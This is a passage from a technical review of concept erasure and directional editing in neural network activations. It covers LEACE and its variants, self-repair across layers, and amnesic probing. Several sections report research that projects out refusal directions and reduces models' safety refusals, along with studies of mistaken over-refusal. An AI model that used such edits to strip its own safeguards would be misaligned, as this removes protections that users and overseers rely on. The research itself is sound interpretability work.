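The other 80 settings involve photographs of faces, and some have controls closely related to the concept. For example, the edit might have to remove the person's sex but preserve whether they have a beard or are wearing lipstick. With these related controls and a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 19 of 40 attributes and reduced the probe to chance accuracy for 15. The corresponding counts were 20 and 11 for LEACE, and 2 and 2 for Obliviator. Even the best method often fails to separate concepts that overlap this much.

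These results call for caution. MANCE++ produces a sequence of 60 edits, and the evaluation reports the one with the least leakage on the test examples, which favours methods with many edits to choose from. The test probe is also a small neural network of the same general type as the one MANCE++ trains against, and the kernel experiment showed that an eraser can succeed against its own type of classifier while failing against others. *MANCE* describes its scores as measurements with a fixed probe, not guarantees.

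The amount of training data may matter too. After LEACE, this probe detected gender in biographies 74.3% of the time, compared with 98.6% for Saillenfest and Lemberger's. This probe was trained on 7,200 examples, while Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 biographies for training. They also used a different language model, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the probe.

It is also unclear how much staying near natural activations helps. A variant without this constraint left 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within the 3-point damage limit in only 30 settings. But it also removed the cap on how far each activation can move, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of direction.

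MANCE++ is much slower than LEACE. In one typical setting, fitting and applying it took about eight minutes, compared with about four seconds for LEACE. It also requires another search for neighbours for each new activation.

The group d_model, which trains AI agents to do interpretability research, asked language-model agents to invent new erasers. It reports that the resulting erasers withstood nonlinear probes better than LEACE, with equally precise edits. This kind of search favors any eraser that defeats the chosen probe, so it is especially important to test the results with types of classifier that the agents never saw.

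### When erasing more makes learning easier

Quadratic erasure removes differences in both means and covariances, so we might expect it to be strictly better than LEACE. Quirke and Belrose found that it can do the opposite of what is intended. They removed information about the class label from three image datasets, trained networks from scratch on the edited images, and measured how hard the classes were to learn. Besides LEACE, they tried three kinds of quadratic erasure:

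- QLEACE is the label-dependent extension of LEACE mentioned earlier, which gives every class the same mean and covariance.
- ALF-QLEACE applies one projection to all images, deleting the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. It removes only part of the quadratic information.
- Gradient-based erasure adjusts the images directly until the means and covariances nearly match. It produces no rule that could be applied to new images.

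LEACE made learning harder with every dataset and type of network, and the effect varied little with the network's width or depth. QLEACE usually had a larger effect than LEACE in simpler networks. In two modern architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, QLEACE slowed early training more than any other edit. But after about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), the loss fell sharply and ended lower than for networks trained on unedited images. This is the backfiring described earlier, in which networks learn to use traces of the labels that the edit added. It also happened on one dataset in simple networks with two or three layers.

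The table gives description lengths for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with every pixel position rescaled to have the same mean and variance. Lower numbers mean the classes were easier to learn.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
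| ConvNeXt | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

For ConvNeXt, QLEACE reduced the description length by two thirds, while LEACE increased it slightly, within the margin of error. Swin's description length rose after QLEACE, even though erasure backfired on Swin in the other experiments, because this measure also includes the network's slow start.

Backfiring is a serious problem for testing erasure because the result can depend on how long the probe is trained. A researcher who stopped training a ConvNeXt probe after ten epochs would have concluded that QLEACE worked better than LEACE, but with longer training would have found that QLEACE had made the classes easier to identify.

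ALF-QLEACE treats every image alike, so it can't add label information. It also applies LEACE as its first step, yet in most cases it made learning easier than LEACE alone did. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing the directions with the most variance helps networks learn in general, much as normalising the data does. They tested this by normalising the images before the edit, but the results were ambiguous. They recommend caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE reliable for making a feature harder to learn.

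### Is complete erasure possible?

*LEACE* conjectures that protecting a concept against all nonlinear classifiers is intractable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, go further and present a theorem that it is impossible without destroying everything else. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The activations have finite variance.
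- The concept has a finite number of categories, and the activations contain some information about it.
- The edit can be any function of the activation, and the damage it causes is the mean squared change to the activations.

The theorem states that replacing every activation with the overall average does less damage than any other edit that makes the activations independent of the concept. If this were true, complete erasure would never be worthwhile.

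A simple example contradicts it. In the earlier case, a number is equally likely to be 1 or 7 with the concept, and equally likely to be 1 or 3 without it. Suppose the groups are equally large, and we change every 3 and every 7 to 5 and leave every 1 alone. Both groups are now equally likely to be 1 or 5, so no classifier can detect the concept. We can still tell from the edited number whether the original was 1. The mean squared change is 2, compared with 6 if we replaced every value with the overall average of 3.

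In one step of the proof, Yang and colleagues mistakenly write that because the edited activation is independent of the concept, it must be constant once we know the concept. Independence only means that the edited activation has the same distribution for every value of the concept. In the example, it takes the values 1 and 5 equally often in each group. The proof uses the incorrect claim to conclude that a cross-term is zero, but in the example the cross-term is 4.

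Complete erasure can still sometimes destroy all the information in an activation. Suppose the whole activation is a single yes/no feature, present in 40% of one class and 60% of the other. If an edit produces different outputs for "yes" and "no", its outputs will also differ between the classes on average. To hide the class, the edit has to produce the same output for both values, which erases the feature too.

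How much can survive therefore depends on the data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies the most information an edit can preserve while removing a concept perfectly, and constructs an erasure function for this purpose. The function requires the representations to take a finite number of values with a known distribution, as in the example with 1, 3 and 7. According to the paper, this distribution may be hard to estimate from limited data.

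This restriction is severe for language models. We could merge 3 and 7 because we knew exactly how often each value occurred in each group. An activation of 2,880 numbers will rarely occur twice, so we would have to estimate a distribution over a vast space from limited examples. Complete erasure is possible in principle for some data, but nobody has a practical way to guarantee it for a language model's activations. This conclusion is closer to the conjecture in *LEACE* than to the claimed impossibility theorem.

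### Does the leftover information matter?

*LEACE* suggests that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary for neural networks, because interpretability research has often found that networks encode features in linear subspaces. If later layers don't use the nonlinear traces of a concept, those traces don't affect the model's output. However, someone with access to the activations could still use them to infer private information.

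One result from Ravfogel and colleagues supports this view. They tested whether word vectors associated men's names with scientific fields and women's names with artistic ones. The strength of this association fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 after erasure, and linear erasure did as well as the nonlinear versions. The test compares similarities between word vectors, so it may not depend on information that only a nonlinear classifier can extract.

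The experiment with tweets supports the opposite conclusion. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained nonlinear classifiers to label tweets as happy or sad, and compared results for African American English and Standard American English. On the original vectors, the proportion of tweets labelled happy differed by about 13 percentage points between the dialects. LEACE reduced the difference to 8.5 points, and KRaM, the neural network eraser, reduced it to about 2. The classifier probably relied on dialect information that LEACE had left behind. However, it was trained on the edited vectors, so it could learn to use that information, unlike a language model whose training is finished.

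There is less evidence about finished models. A commenter on d_model's post described an experiment with ESM-2, a model that predicts the amino acids in proteins. They removed the difference in means between two kinds of protein structure, helices and strands. They then made a second edit, inspired by QLEACE, to remove differences in the shape of the two groups' distributions. This lowered the probability the model gave the correct amino acid by 2%, which the commenter took as a sign that the model uses this nonlinear information. But the edit might have lowered it by damaging other information the model uses. To find out, we would need to compare the drop with the one caused by an equally large edit that doesn't change the distributions' shapes.

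## Do other directions and later layers restore the concept?

A projection removes one direction from the activations at one layer, and sometimes only at certain tokens. The concept can still reach the model's output along other directions in the same activation, through copies at other tokens, or through later layers that recompute it from the unedited text. Copies along other directions are the easiest to deal with, and recomputation is the hardest because the model may use the same components that first computed the concept.

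### Copies within one activation

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation contains a label y twice, as (y, y), and a probe uses only the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), which a new probe can still use. If the model's later layers use the first number, the model fails at its task even though the label is still there, but if they use the second, its behaviour doesn't change.

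Jiang tested small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the models' task accuracy by close to a third, although new probes still detected the nesting depth as well as before.

This kind of redundancy does not prevent linear guardedness. In the example, the difference in means points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction reduces the difference to (0, 0). Jiang used INLP instead, deleting directions until linear probes failed. This reduced the relative task accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. The models depended on the information, but not on any single direction that a probe had found. Nonlinear traces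 can survive both methods.

### Why an edit at one layer does not bind the next

For example, a token's activation after layer 1 might be (z, 0), where z is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. An earlier token's activation also contains z. In layer 2, an attention head copies z from the earlier token and adds (0, z) to the later token's activation, so the unedited activation after layer 2 is (z, z).

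Deleting the first direction after layer 1 leaves (0, 0), which contains no information about the concept. But the attention head then adds (0, z), which fully restores it. To prevent this, we could also delete the difference in means after layer 2, which points along (1, 1) in the unedited model. But after the first edit, the difference points along (0, 1), so (1, 1) is the wrong direction to delete.

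| Edit | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (z, 0) | (z, z) |
| Layer 1 only | (0, 0) | (0, z) |
| Layer 2 only | (z, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Both, each fitted on the unedited model | (0, 0) | (−z/2, z/2) |
| Both, layer 2 fitted with the layer 1 edit in place | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Here, two edits that each remove the concept at their own layer leave it fully detectable when combined, which is worse than using the second edit alone. To avoid this, we have to run the model with the first edit applied, record the new activations at layer 2, and fit the second edit to those. *LEACE* uses this order for concept scrubbing and warns that erasers fitted independently on the unedited model may fail to erase the concept.

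Deleting the same direction at every layer stops later layers from writing the concept back along that direction, but they can still write it along another. In the example, deleting (1, 0) after both layers leaves (0, z).

We could also edit the earlier token so that the attention head has nothing to copy, but we would have to do this before the information spreads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied how models recover when some of their input tokens are corrupted. It copied activations from an uncorrupted run into the corrupted one, one position at a time, to see which positions affected the result. At first, the corrupted positions mattered most. By layers 3 and 4, the clean positions had the larger effect, and in late layers almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. In pretrained models, the effect also shifted from corrupted to clean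 positions on all three tasks. The experiment corrupted inputs rather than projecting out a direction, but its results suggest that an edit to a single token can come too late after only a few layers.

Even editing every token at one layer may not remove a concept permanently. If a biography contains the words "her husband", later layers can combine information about the two words to infer the subject's probable gender, unless the edit also removed the information needed for this inference. Projecting out only a gender direction would not normally remove all of that information.

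### The Hydra effect

Evidence that models compensate for damage first came from experiments that removed whole components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

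1. They calculated the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token.
2. They replaced the layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, let the rest of the network respond, and measured how much the score changed.

For most prompts and layers, the second effect was smaller than the first. We would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. At middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

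Two processes compensated for the removed layer. In some cases, a later attention layer had a larger effect than before, as if it were replacing the missing one. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. The second process involved late MLP layers, which process each token separately. These layers normally reduce the preferred token's score, but they reduced it less when the layer supporting that token was gone. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from this second process.

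Earlier researchers suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

### What self-repair consists of

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect by removing individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

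"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that several model families partly compensate for the removal of an attention head, mostly in later layers. The amount of this self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The share of the head's effect that was restored also differed across heads and prompts.

Part of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains, including other evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

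Normalisation also enlarges what remains after a projection. If the deleted direction accounts for 10% of an activation's squared length, the rest becomes about 5% larger (1/√0.9 ≈ 1.05), including any trace of the concept in the other directions. Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacement by zero, which changes the length most. For a projection, this is another reason to set the component along the deleted direction to its average.

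Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has taken over. A small number of neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts, so there was no fixed repair circuit to switch off.

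Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer corrects some of its remaining errors. If one head's contribution is missing, a later head can detect the resulting error and correct it. Some heads do seem to act as backups in this way, but other heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have backups.

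These experiments removed the complete output of a layer or head, which may contain many concepts, and measured the effect on one token's score. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features also have a Hydra effect. Compensation for a deleted head makes compensation for a deleted direction plausible, but we can't infer from these results how much to expect.

### Newer evidence of compensation

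More recent work suggests that layers correct one another even when nobody has edited the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added to the residual stream, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. In one model, OLMo 7B, the pattern appeared about a fifth of the way through training.

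Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was responding to the other by scaling the first layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling it made the next layer's contribution oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's contribution pointed in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. This looks like self-repair, but they caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

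They also measured how a layer responds to small changes along particular directions. If we add an amount c along a direction v, and the layer responds by adding λc along v, the total change is (1 + λ)c. Among the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution, λ clustered around two values:

- When λ = −1, the next layer cancels the component completely. Deleting it beforehand makes no difference along v after that layer, since it would have disappeared anyway.
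- When λ = 0.5, the next layer reinforces the component. Deleting it has one and a half times the effect.

Two projections that remove the same amount from an activation could therefore affect the model very differently. However, the formula is only an approximation for small changes, and Patrawala and colleagues did not apply it to concept directions. They suggest that such corrections explain why researchers often have to add a very large multiple of a direction to change a model's behaviour, but did not test this.

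Models can also recover through the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added directions for irrelevant topics to models' activations while the models answered questions. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer. It recovered this way in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. Without the added directions, no model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials.

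Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the text. When an unedited model received an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself more often than the edited model did. Adding a direction is different from projecting one out, and 3.8% is a low rate. But an edit to activations does not directly control the text a model has written, so if that text reveals the erased concept, the model can read it again as input.

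### Is refusal one direction or many?

Refusal is a useful test case because several groups have asked how many directions it involves. Arditi and colleagues (2024) projected out the refusal direction mentioned earlier and concluded that this one direction mediates refusal. Adding it also made models refuse harmless requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The refused requests included ones that involved crime or hate speech, were incomplete, were impossible for the model, or assumed it was a person. In a Gemma model, the difference-in-means directions for these kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions estimated from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling error does not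 explain the differences between kinds.

A cosine of 0.5 between the directions could be partly an artefact, because 10 of the 11 directions are differences from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages of three groups of activations are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from one average to the other two have a cosine of exactly 0.5. Two kinds of refusal could therefore produce this cosine even if they had nothing in common except being different from the harmless prompts. Subtracting a shared average causes a similar problem in neuroscience, where it introduces negative correlations.

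Interventions provide better evidence for a shared part. Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse more, and the rates rose in similar ways for harmful and harmless requests. Most rates were close to 100% at the main strengths tested, which would hide differences between the directions, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions did affect the reasons models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that cited its limitations, while the crime direction mostly produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. These differences were less clear in Llama.

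Deleting the direction for unsafe requests largely suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a direction estimated from all the categories together had a much broader effect. In a separate comparison on a pooled set of prompts, most single-category directions transferred poorly. That comparison measured transfer differently, so we should not combine the figures, but both results suggest that refusal has a part shared across categories and parts specific to each one.

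Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* whether a model uses the same direction when it refuses by mistake as when it refuses correctly. For example, a model might decline to translate a sentence because it mentions violence, although translating it would be harmless. They estimated separate refusal directions for different tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and calculated how much of each set of directions a single direction could capture.

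| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The 79.7% measures how similar the directions are, not the share of refusals that one direction explains. In Llama, one direction describes refusal of harmful requests well but mistaken refusal poorly. In the other two models, the gap is only 4 to 6 percentage points, so these results don't show that mistaken refusal generally needs many more directions.

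Removing the general refusal direction from Llama reduced mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but reduced correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. A method that took the task into account eliminated the mistaken refusals in this test and left correct refusals at 30%. Removing the general direction was therefore a poor way to correct the mistaken refusals, even though it greatly reduced them.

The results of Joad and colleagues and of Maskey and colleagues are easier to reconcile on a similar scale. If 11 directions of equal length all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, the best single direction captures 6/11, or about 55%, of their total squared length. That is well below the 74% to 80% that Maskey and colleagues found for harmful requests. But Maskey and colleagues varied the task, while Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing. We expect a single direction to describe refusals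 of harmful requests better than it describes a range of responses from refusing to help with a crime to asking for missing information.

There is also some evidence of self-repair in refusal. Joad and colleagues describe work by Prakash and others, who found refusal features that stay inactive unless earlier ones are suppressed. Joad and colleagues also cite a study by Wollschläger and others, in which several independent directions could each mediate refusal. A single direction can have a large effect on a behaviour even when the model has other ways to produce that behaviour.

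### When a few directions are enough

A low-rank edit, which deletes only a few directions, can change behaviour without erasing the concept. To do so, it must remove the directions that later layers use, at the tokens where they use them, and the network must have no other effective way to produce the same behaviour. The bracket task partly met these conditions, and the models' accuracy fell sharply while the information remained in the activations.

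*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports the effect of deleting, at all 80 layers of a model, a direction for a behaviour it calls derailing, so that no later layer could write the direction back. Over two tests of 50 prompts each, derailing fell from 44 cases to 14, while deleting a random direction left 42. The direction clearly mattered, but the 14 remaining cases cannot have depended on later layers restoring it.

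A reduction of two thirds might satisfy someone who wants a model to show a bad habit less often, but a safety measure that has to work every time would be inadequate if it left 14 cases in 100.

Projecting out a few directions is least likely to be enough when the behaviour has several causes, as refusal does, or when the model can infer the concept from its context. In those cases, fitting the edits in order and applying them at every token blocks some of the ways the model could recover the concept, but others may remain. We can look for these by training new probes at later layers and other tokens while the edit is active, and by testing the behaviour on kinds of prompts not used to choose the direction.

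## What does a change in behaviour after projection prove?

Researchers often delete a concept from a model's activations to find out whether the model uses it. If the behaviour changes, they conclude that it does, but that follows only if the edit removed nothing else the model needs. If the behaviour stays the same, they may conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, but that follows only if the edit removed the concept from everywhere the model could get it. Real edits rarely meet either condition fully.

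### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built a method on this reasoning to find which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words, since a probe can only detect whether the information is present. They applied INLP to BERT's last layer until linear classifiers could no longer predict a property, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

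In this version of the test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so it predicted about 94% of them correctly without any edit. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before the edit | Word accuracy after the edit | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
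| Part of speech (45 types) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of which information BERT relied on. Probes identified the starts of phrases 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance.

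The kind of mistake BERT made is better evidence than the fall in accuracy. When the words to be predicted were hidden, deleting the directions for the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. After random directions were deleted instead, accuracy on determiners was 84%. With the part-of-speech directions deleted, BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, for example predicting "rotate" instead of "and", as we would expect from a model that could no longer distinguish parts of speech.

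INLP deleted a third of BERT's activation space to remove 12 parts of speech, and nearly all of it to remove grammatical relations. When the words were hidden, INLP had to delete the entire space to remove grammatical relations. Accuracy was then 4.67% after either INLP or random deletion, so that test can't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

### The same experiment with a smaller edit

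*LEACE* reports a rerun of the part-of-speech experiment, again with visible words, in which one layer of BERT was edited at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in them) by 360, but a classifier could still detect part of speech. LEACE reduced the rank by only 17, and 17 directions are enough to separate 18 part-of-speech types.

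INLP and LEACE gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. The largest effect came from editing layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE. LEACE edits before layer 8 made little difference.

The original study had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, even though it used INLP. Elazar and colleagues measured each layer's effect as the gap between INLP and deleting equally many random directions. In the rerun, INLP deleted 360 directions but the random control deleted only 18, so the comparison was not fair. The effect may have peaked at layer 6 because BERT is most sensitive there to losing hundreds of directions, whatever they represent.

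### Scrubbing every layer

If we edit only one layer, later layers may recompute the concept. Concept scrubbing deals with this by applying LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit with the earlier ones in place. INLP is unsuitable for editing every layer because it deletes so many directions at each one that the model's output becomes gibberish.

The main experiment removed part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models, using labels from an automatic tagger. It fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and tested the models on another 4.2 million. Scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. SAL, or spectral attribute removal, is a cruder orthogonal projection that deletes the cross-covariance directions without adjusting for correlations between the numbers in an activation, and it has no constant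 term to keep the average activation unchanged.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| No model, only token frequencies | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and 2.55 with SAL. Both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, so something else must account for the difference of 1.51 bits. *LEACE* attributes it to collateral damage and notes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. An experiment with LEACE alone could also overestimate it, though by less, since even the smallest edit can harm other features.

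The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. A predictor that uses only token frequencies, not context, would score 2.90 on the LLaMA data. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better, because it could still use token frequencies and the topic of the text. SAL made LLaMA 7B worse than the frequency predictor, and even LEACE did so for Pythia 12B. Some of the loss probably came from giving later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

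### What a random control rules out

Deleting random directions had almost no effect on either model, so the damage can't be explained by the size of the edit alone. This doesn't show that the damage came from losing part-of-speech information, because the directions deleted to remove it may also have carried other information.

Deleting random directions is a weak control. In an activation of 2,880 numbers, 17 random directions account for about 0.6% of the variation on average. Directions that separate nouns from verbs may account for much more, and they are also more likely to overlap with other features the model uses. A stricter control would delete directions for an unrelated concept that account for the same share of the variation.

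Elazar and colleagues checked for the loss of other information in a different way. After the edit, they gave BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its word-prediction step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, though an unedited BERT also gained 3 to 4 points from the same treatment. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so that edit had probably deleted other useful information.

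A full recovery after retraining is reassuring, but it shows only that the remaining information is sufficient for a retrained model. The frozen model might have failed because the edit put that information in a form it had not learned to use, a problem that retraining can correct.

### Correlation is enough to change the output

An edit can change the output of a model that never used the concept. Once an edit achieves linear guardedness, every linear score computed from the activations has the same average for inputs with the concept as for inputs without it. If those averages differed before the edit, the edit has to change the score. For example, BERT's score for "the" should be higher on average when the correct word is a determiner. Erasing part of speech from the last layer therefore has to change that score, however BERT computed it.

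Suppose each activation is (m, p), where m is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and p is positive for men and negative for women. A classifier predicts profession from m alone, so it ignores gender. The dataset has eight people:

- Three male surgeons at (1, 1) and three female nurses at (−1, −1).
- One male nurse at (−1, 3) and one female surgeon at (1, −3).

The difference in means between men and women is (1, 3). It partly reflects profession because most of the surgeons are men. When LEACE removes gender, the first number in each activation becomes 0.75m − 0.25p. The classifier used to give every surgeon a score of 1, but it now gives the male surgeons 0.5 and the female surgeon 1.5. It still classifies everyone's profession correctly, but its scores now depend on gender.

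Deleting a probe's direction can be much worse. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe that looks for the widest gap between two classes can rely on other features even when the concept's own features identify it perfectly. This happens if the examples closest to the boundary also differ in those other features.

In the example, p alone separates men from women, and the closest people are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If the probe uses m + p instead, that distance increases to about 1.41, so training favours weights of (1, 1). Deleting this direction moves the three male surgeons and the three female nurses to the same point, (0, 0), so the profession classifier can no longer distinguish them. A researcher who saw its accuracy collapse would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

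Kumar and colleagues make this criticism of amnesic probing explicitly. In experiments on language tasks, they applied INLP to classifiers that didn't use the concept. The resulting classifiers either used the concept or were less accurate. The more strongly the task and the concept were correlated, the more task information INLP removed, until accuracy fell to chance.

### Features that share a direction

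Collateral damage can also occur when concepts are unrelated in the data but have similar directions in the model. A linear edit that keeps feature A and deletes feature B must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the features' directions. If u and v are unit vectors in the directions of A and B, the part of u perpendicular to v is u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²). The edit turns this part into u, which has length 1.

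At ρ = 0.9, the stretch factor is about 2.3, and anything else in the activation that lies along the stretched vector, including noise, grows by the same factor. If we don't allow the edit to lengthen any vector, deleting B completely must change A's vector by at least 56% of its length. If the two features point in opposite directions (u = −v), any linear edit that deletes B also deletes A.

*Hidden not Deleted* (September 2026) tested the case of opposite directions in small autoencoders, networks that compressed 16 features into four numbers and reconstructed the features from them. LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, which is close to guessing, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.020 to 0.044.

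When the directions are neither the same nor opposite, we can choose in advance which feature to protect. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* does this with a method called SPLICE, which changes the activations as little as possible while erasing the concept and preserving their covariance with a chosen task.

One experiment used prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that", and measured the odds that Llama models would continue with "he" rather than "she". The aim was to remove gender stereotypes, such as the idea that plumbers are men, while keeping facts about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means no effect.

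| Edit | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

The three methods had almost the same effect on stereotypes but very different effects on facts. Someone who measured only stereotypes would have missed most of the unintended damage.

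SPLICE also changed the factual behaviour, strengthening the effect of facts in Llama 2 and weakening it in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance in the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that a frozen model will use them in the same way. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, and it protects only the information we choose in advance.

### When behaviour stays the same

Unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. Deleting information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not harm word prediction. But when Elazar and colleagues deleted it from earlier layers, with the words hidden, prediction got worse, especially after edits to layers 5 to 7. BERT may use this information only before the last layer.

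Early edits can have the opposite problem. With the words visible, the researchers removed part-of-speech information from each of the first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on the later layers. These probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than without the edit. If behaviour hardly changes after such an edit, the model may have recovered the information. Self-repair can also keep behaviour from changing much.

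An output can also fall to nearly zero while the concept remains in the network. In another experiment, *Hidden not Deleted* trained the autoencoders to suppress their output for feature B, without changing the part that compresses the input. B's output fell almost to zero and its AUROC to 0.505. Restoring only that output's constant term, or bias, to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815.

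This worked because a ReLU had been turning the output's negative scores into zeros. Suppose B adds 0.5 to a score whose constant term is −0.8. The score is −0.3 with B and −0.8 without it, so the output is zero both times. If we raise the constant to −0.2, the output is 0.3 with B and still zero without it.

The recovery was only partial. With the threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. In networks with an extra layer, restoring the constant hardly helped, raising the AUROC from 0.509 to 0.538. Restoring the constant also requires its old value, which someone with only the finished model wouldn't know.

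A larger output doesn't prove that the concept has returned, either. The researchers also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value of the score. The output rose, but it was higher for A than for B, and the AUROC was 0.159, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A test of recovery therefore has to include inputs in which the concept is absent.

Further training can hide a feature more thoroughly. Training only the other 15 outputs, while letting the compression change, shrank B's vector from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025. Linear probes then did little better than guessing, but a more flexible classifier based on decision trees still had an AUROC of 0.718. Adding a little noise to the compressed numbers reduced this to about 0.51, so the remaining signal was fragile.

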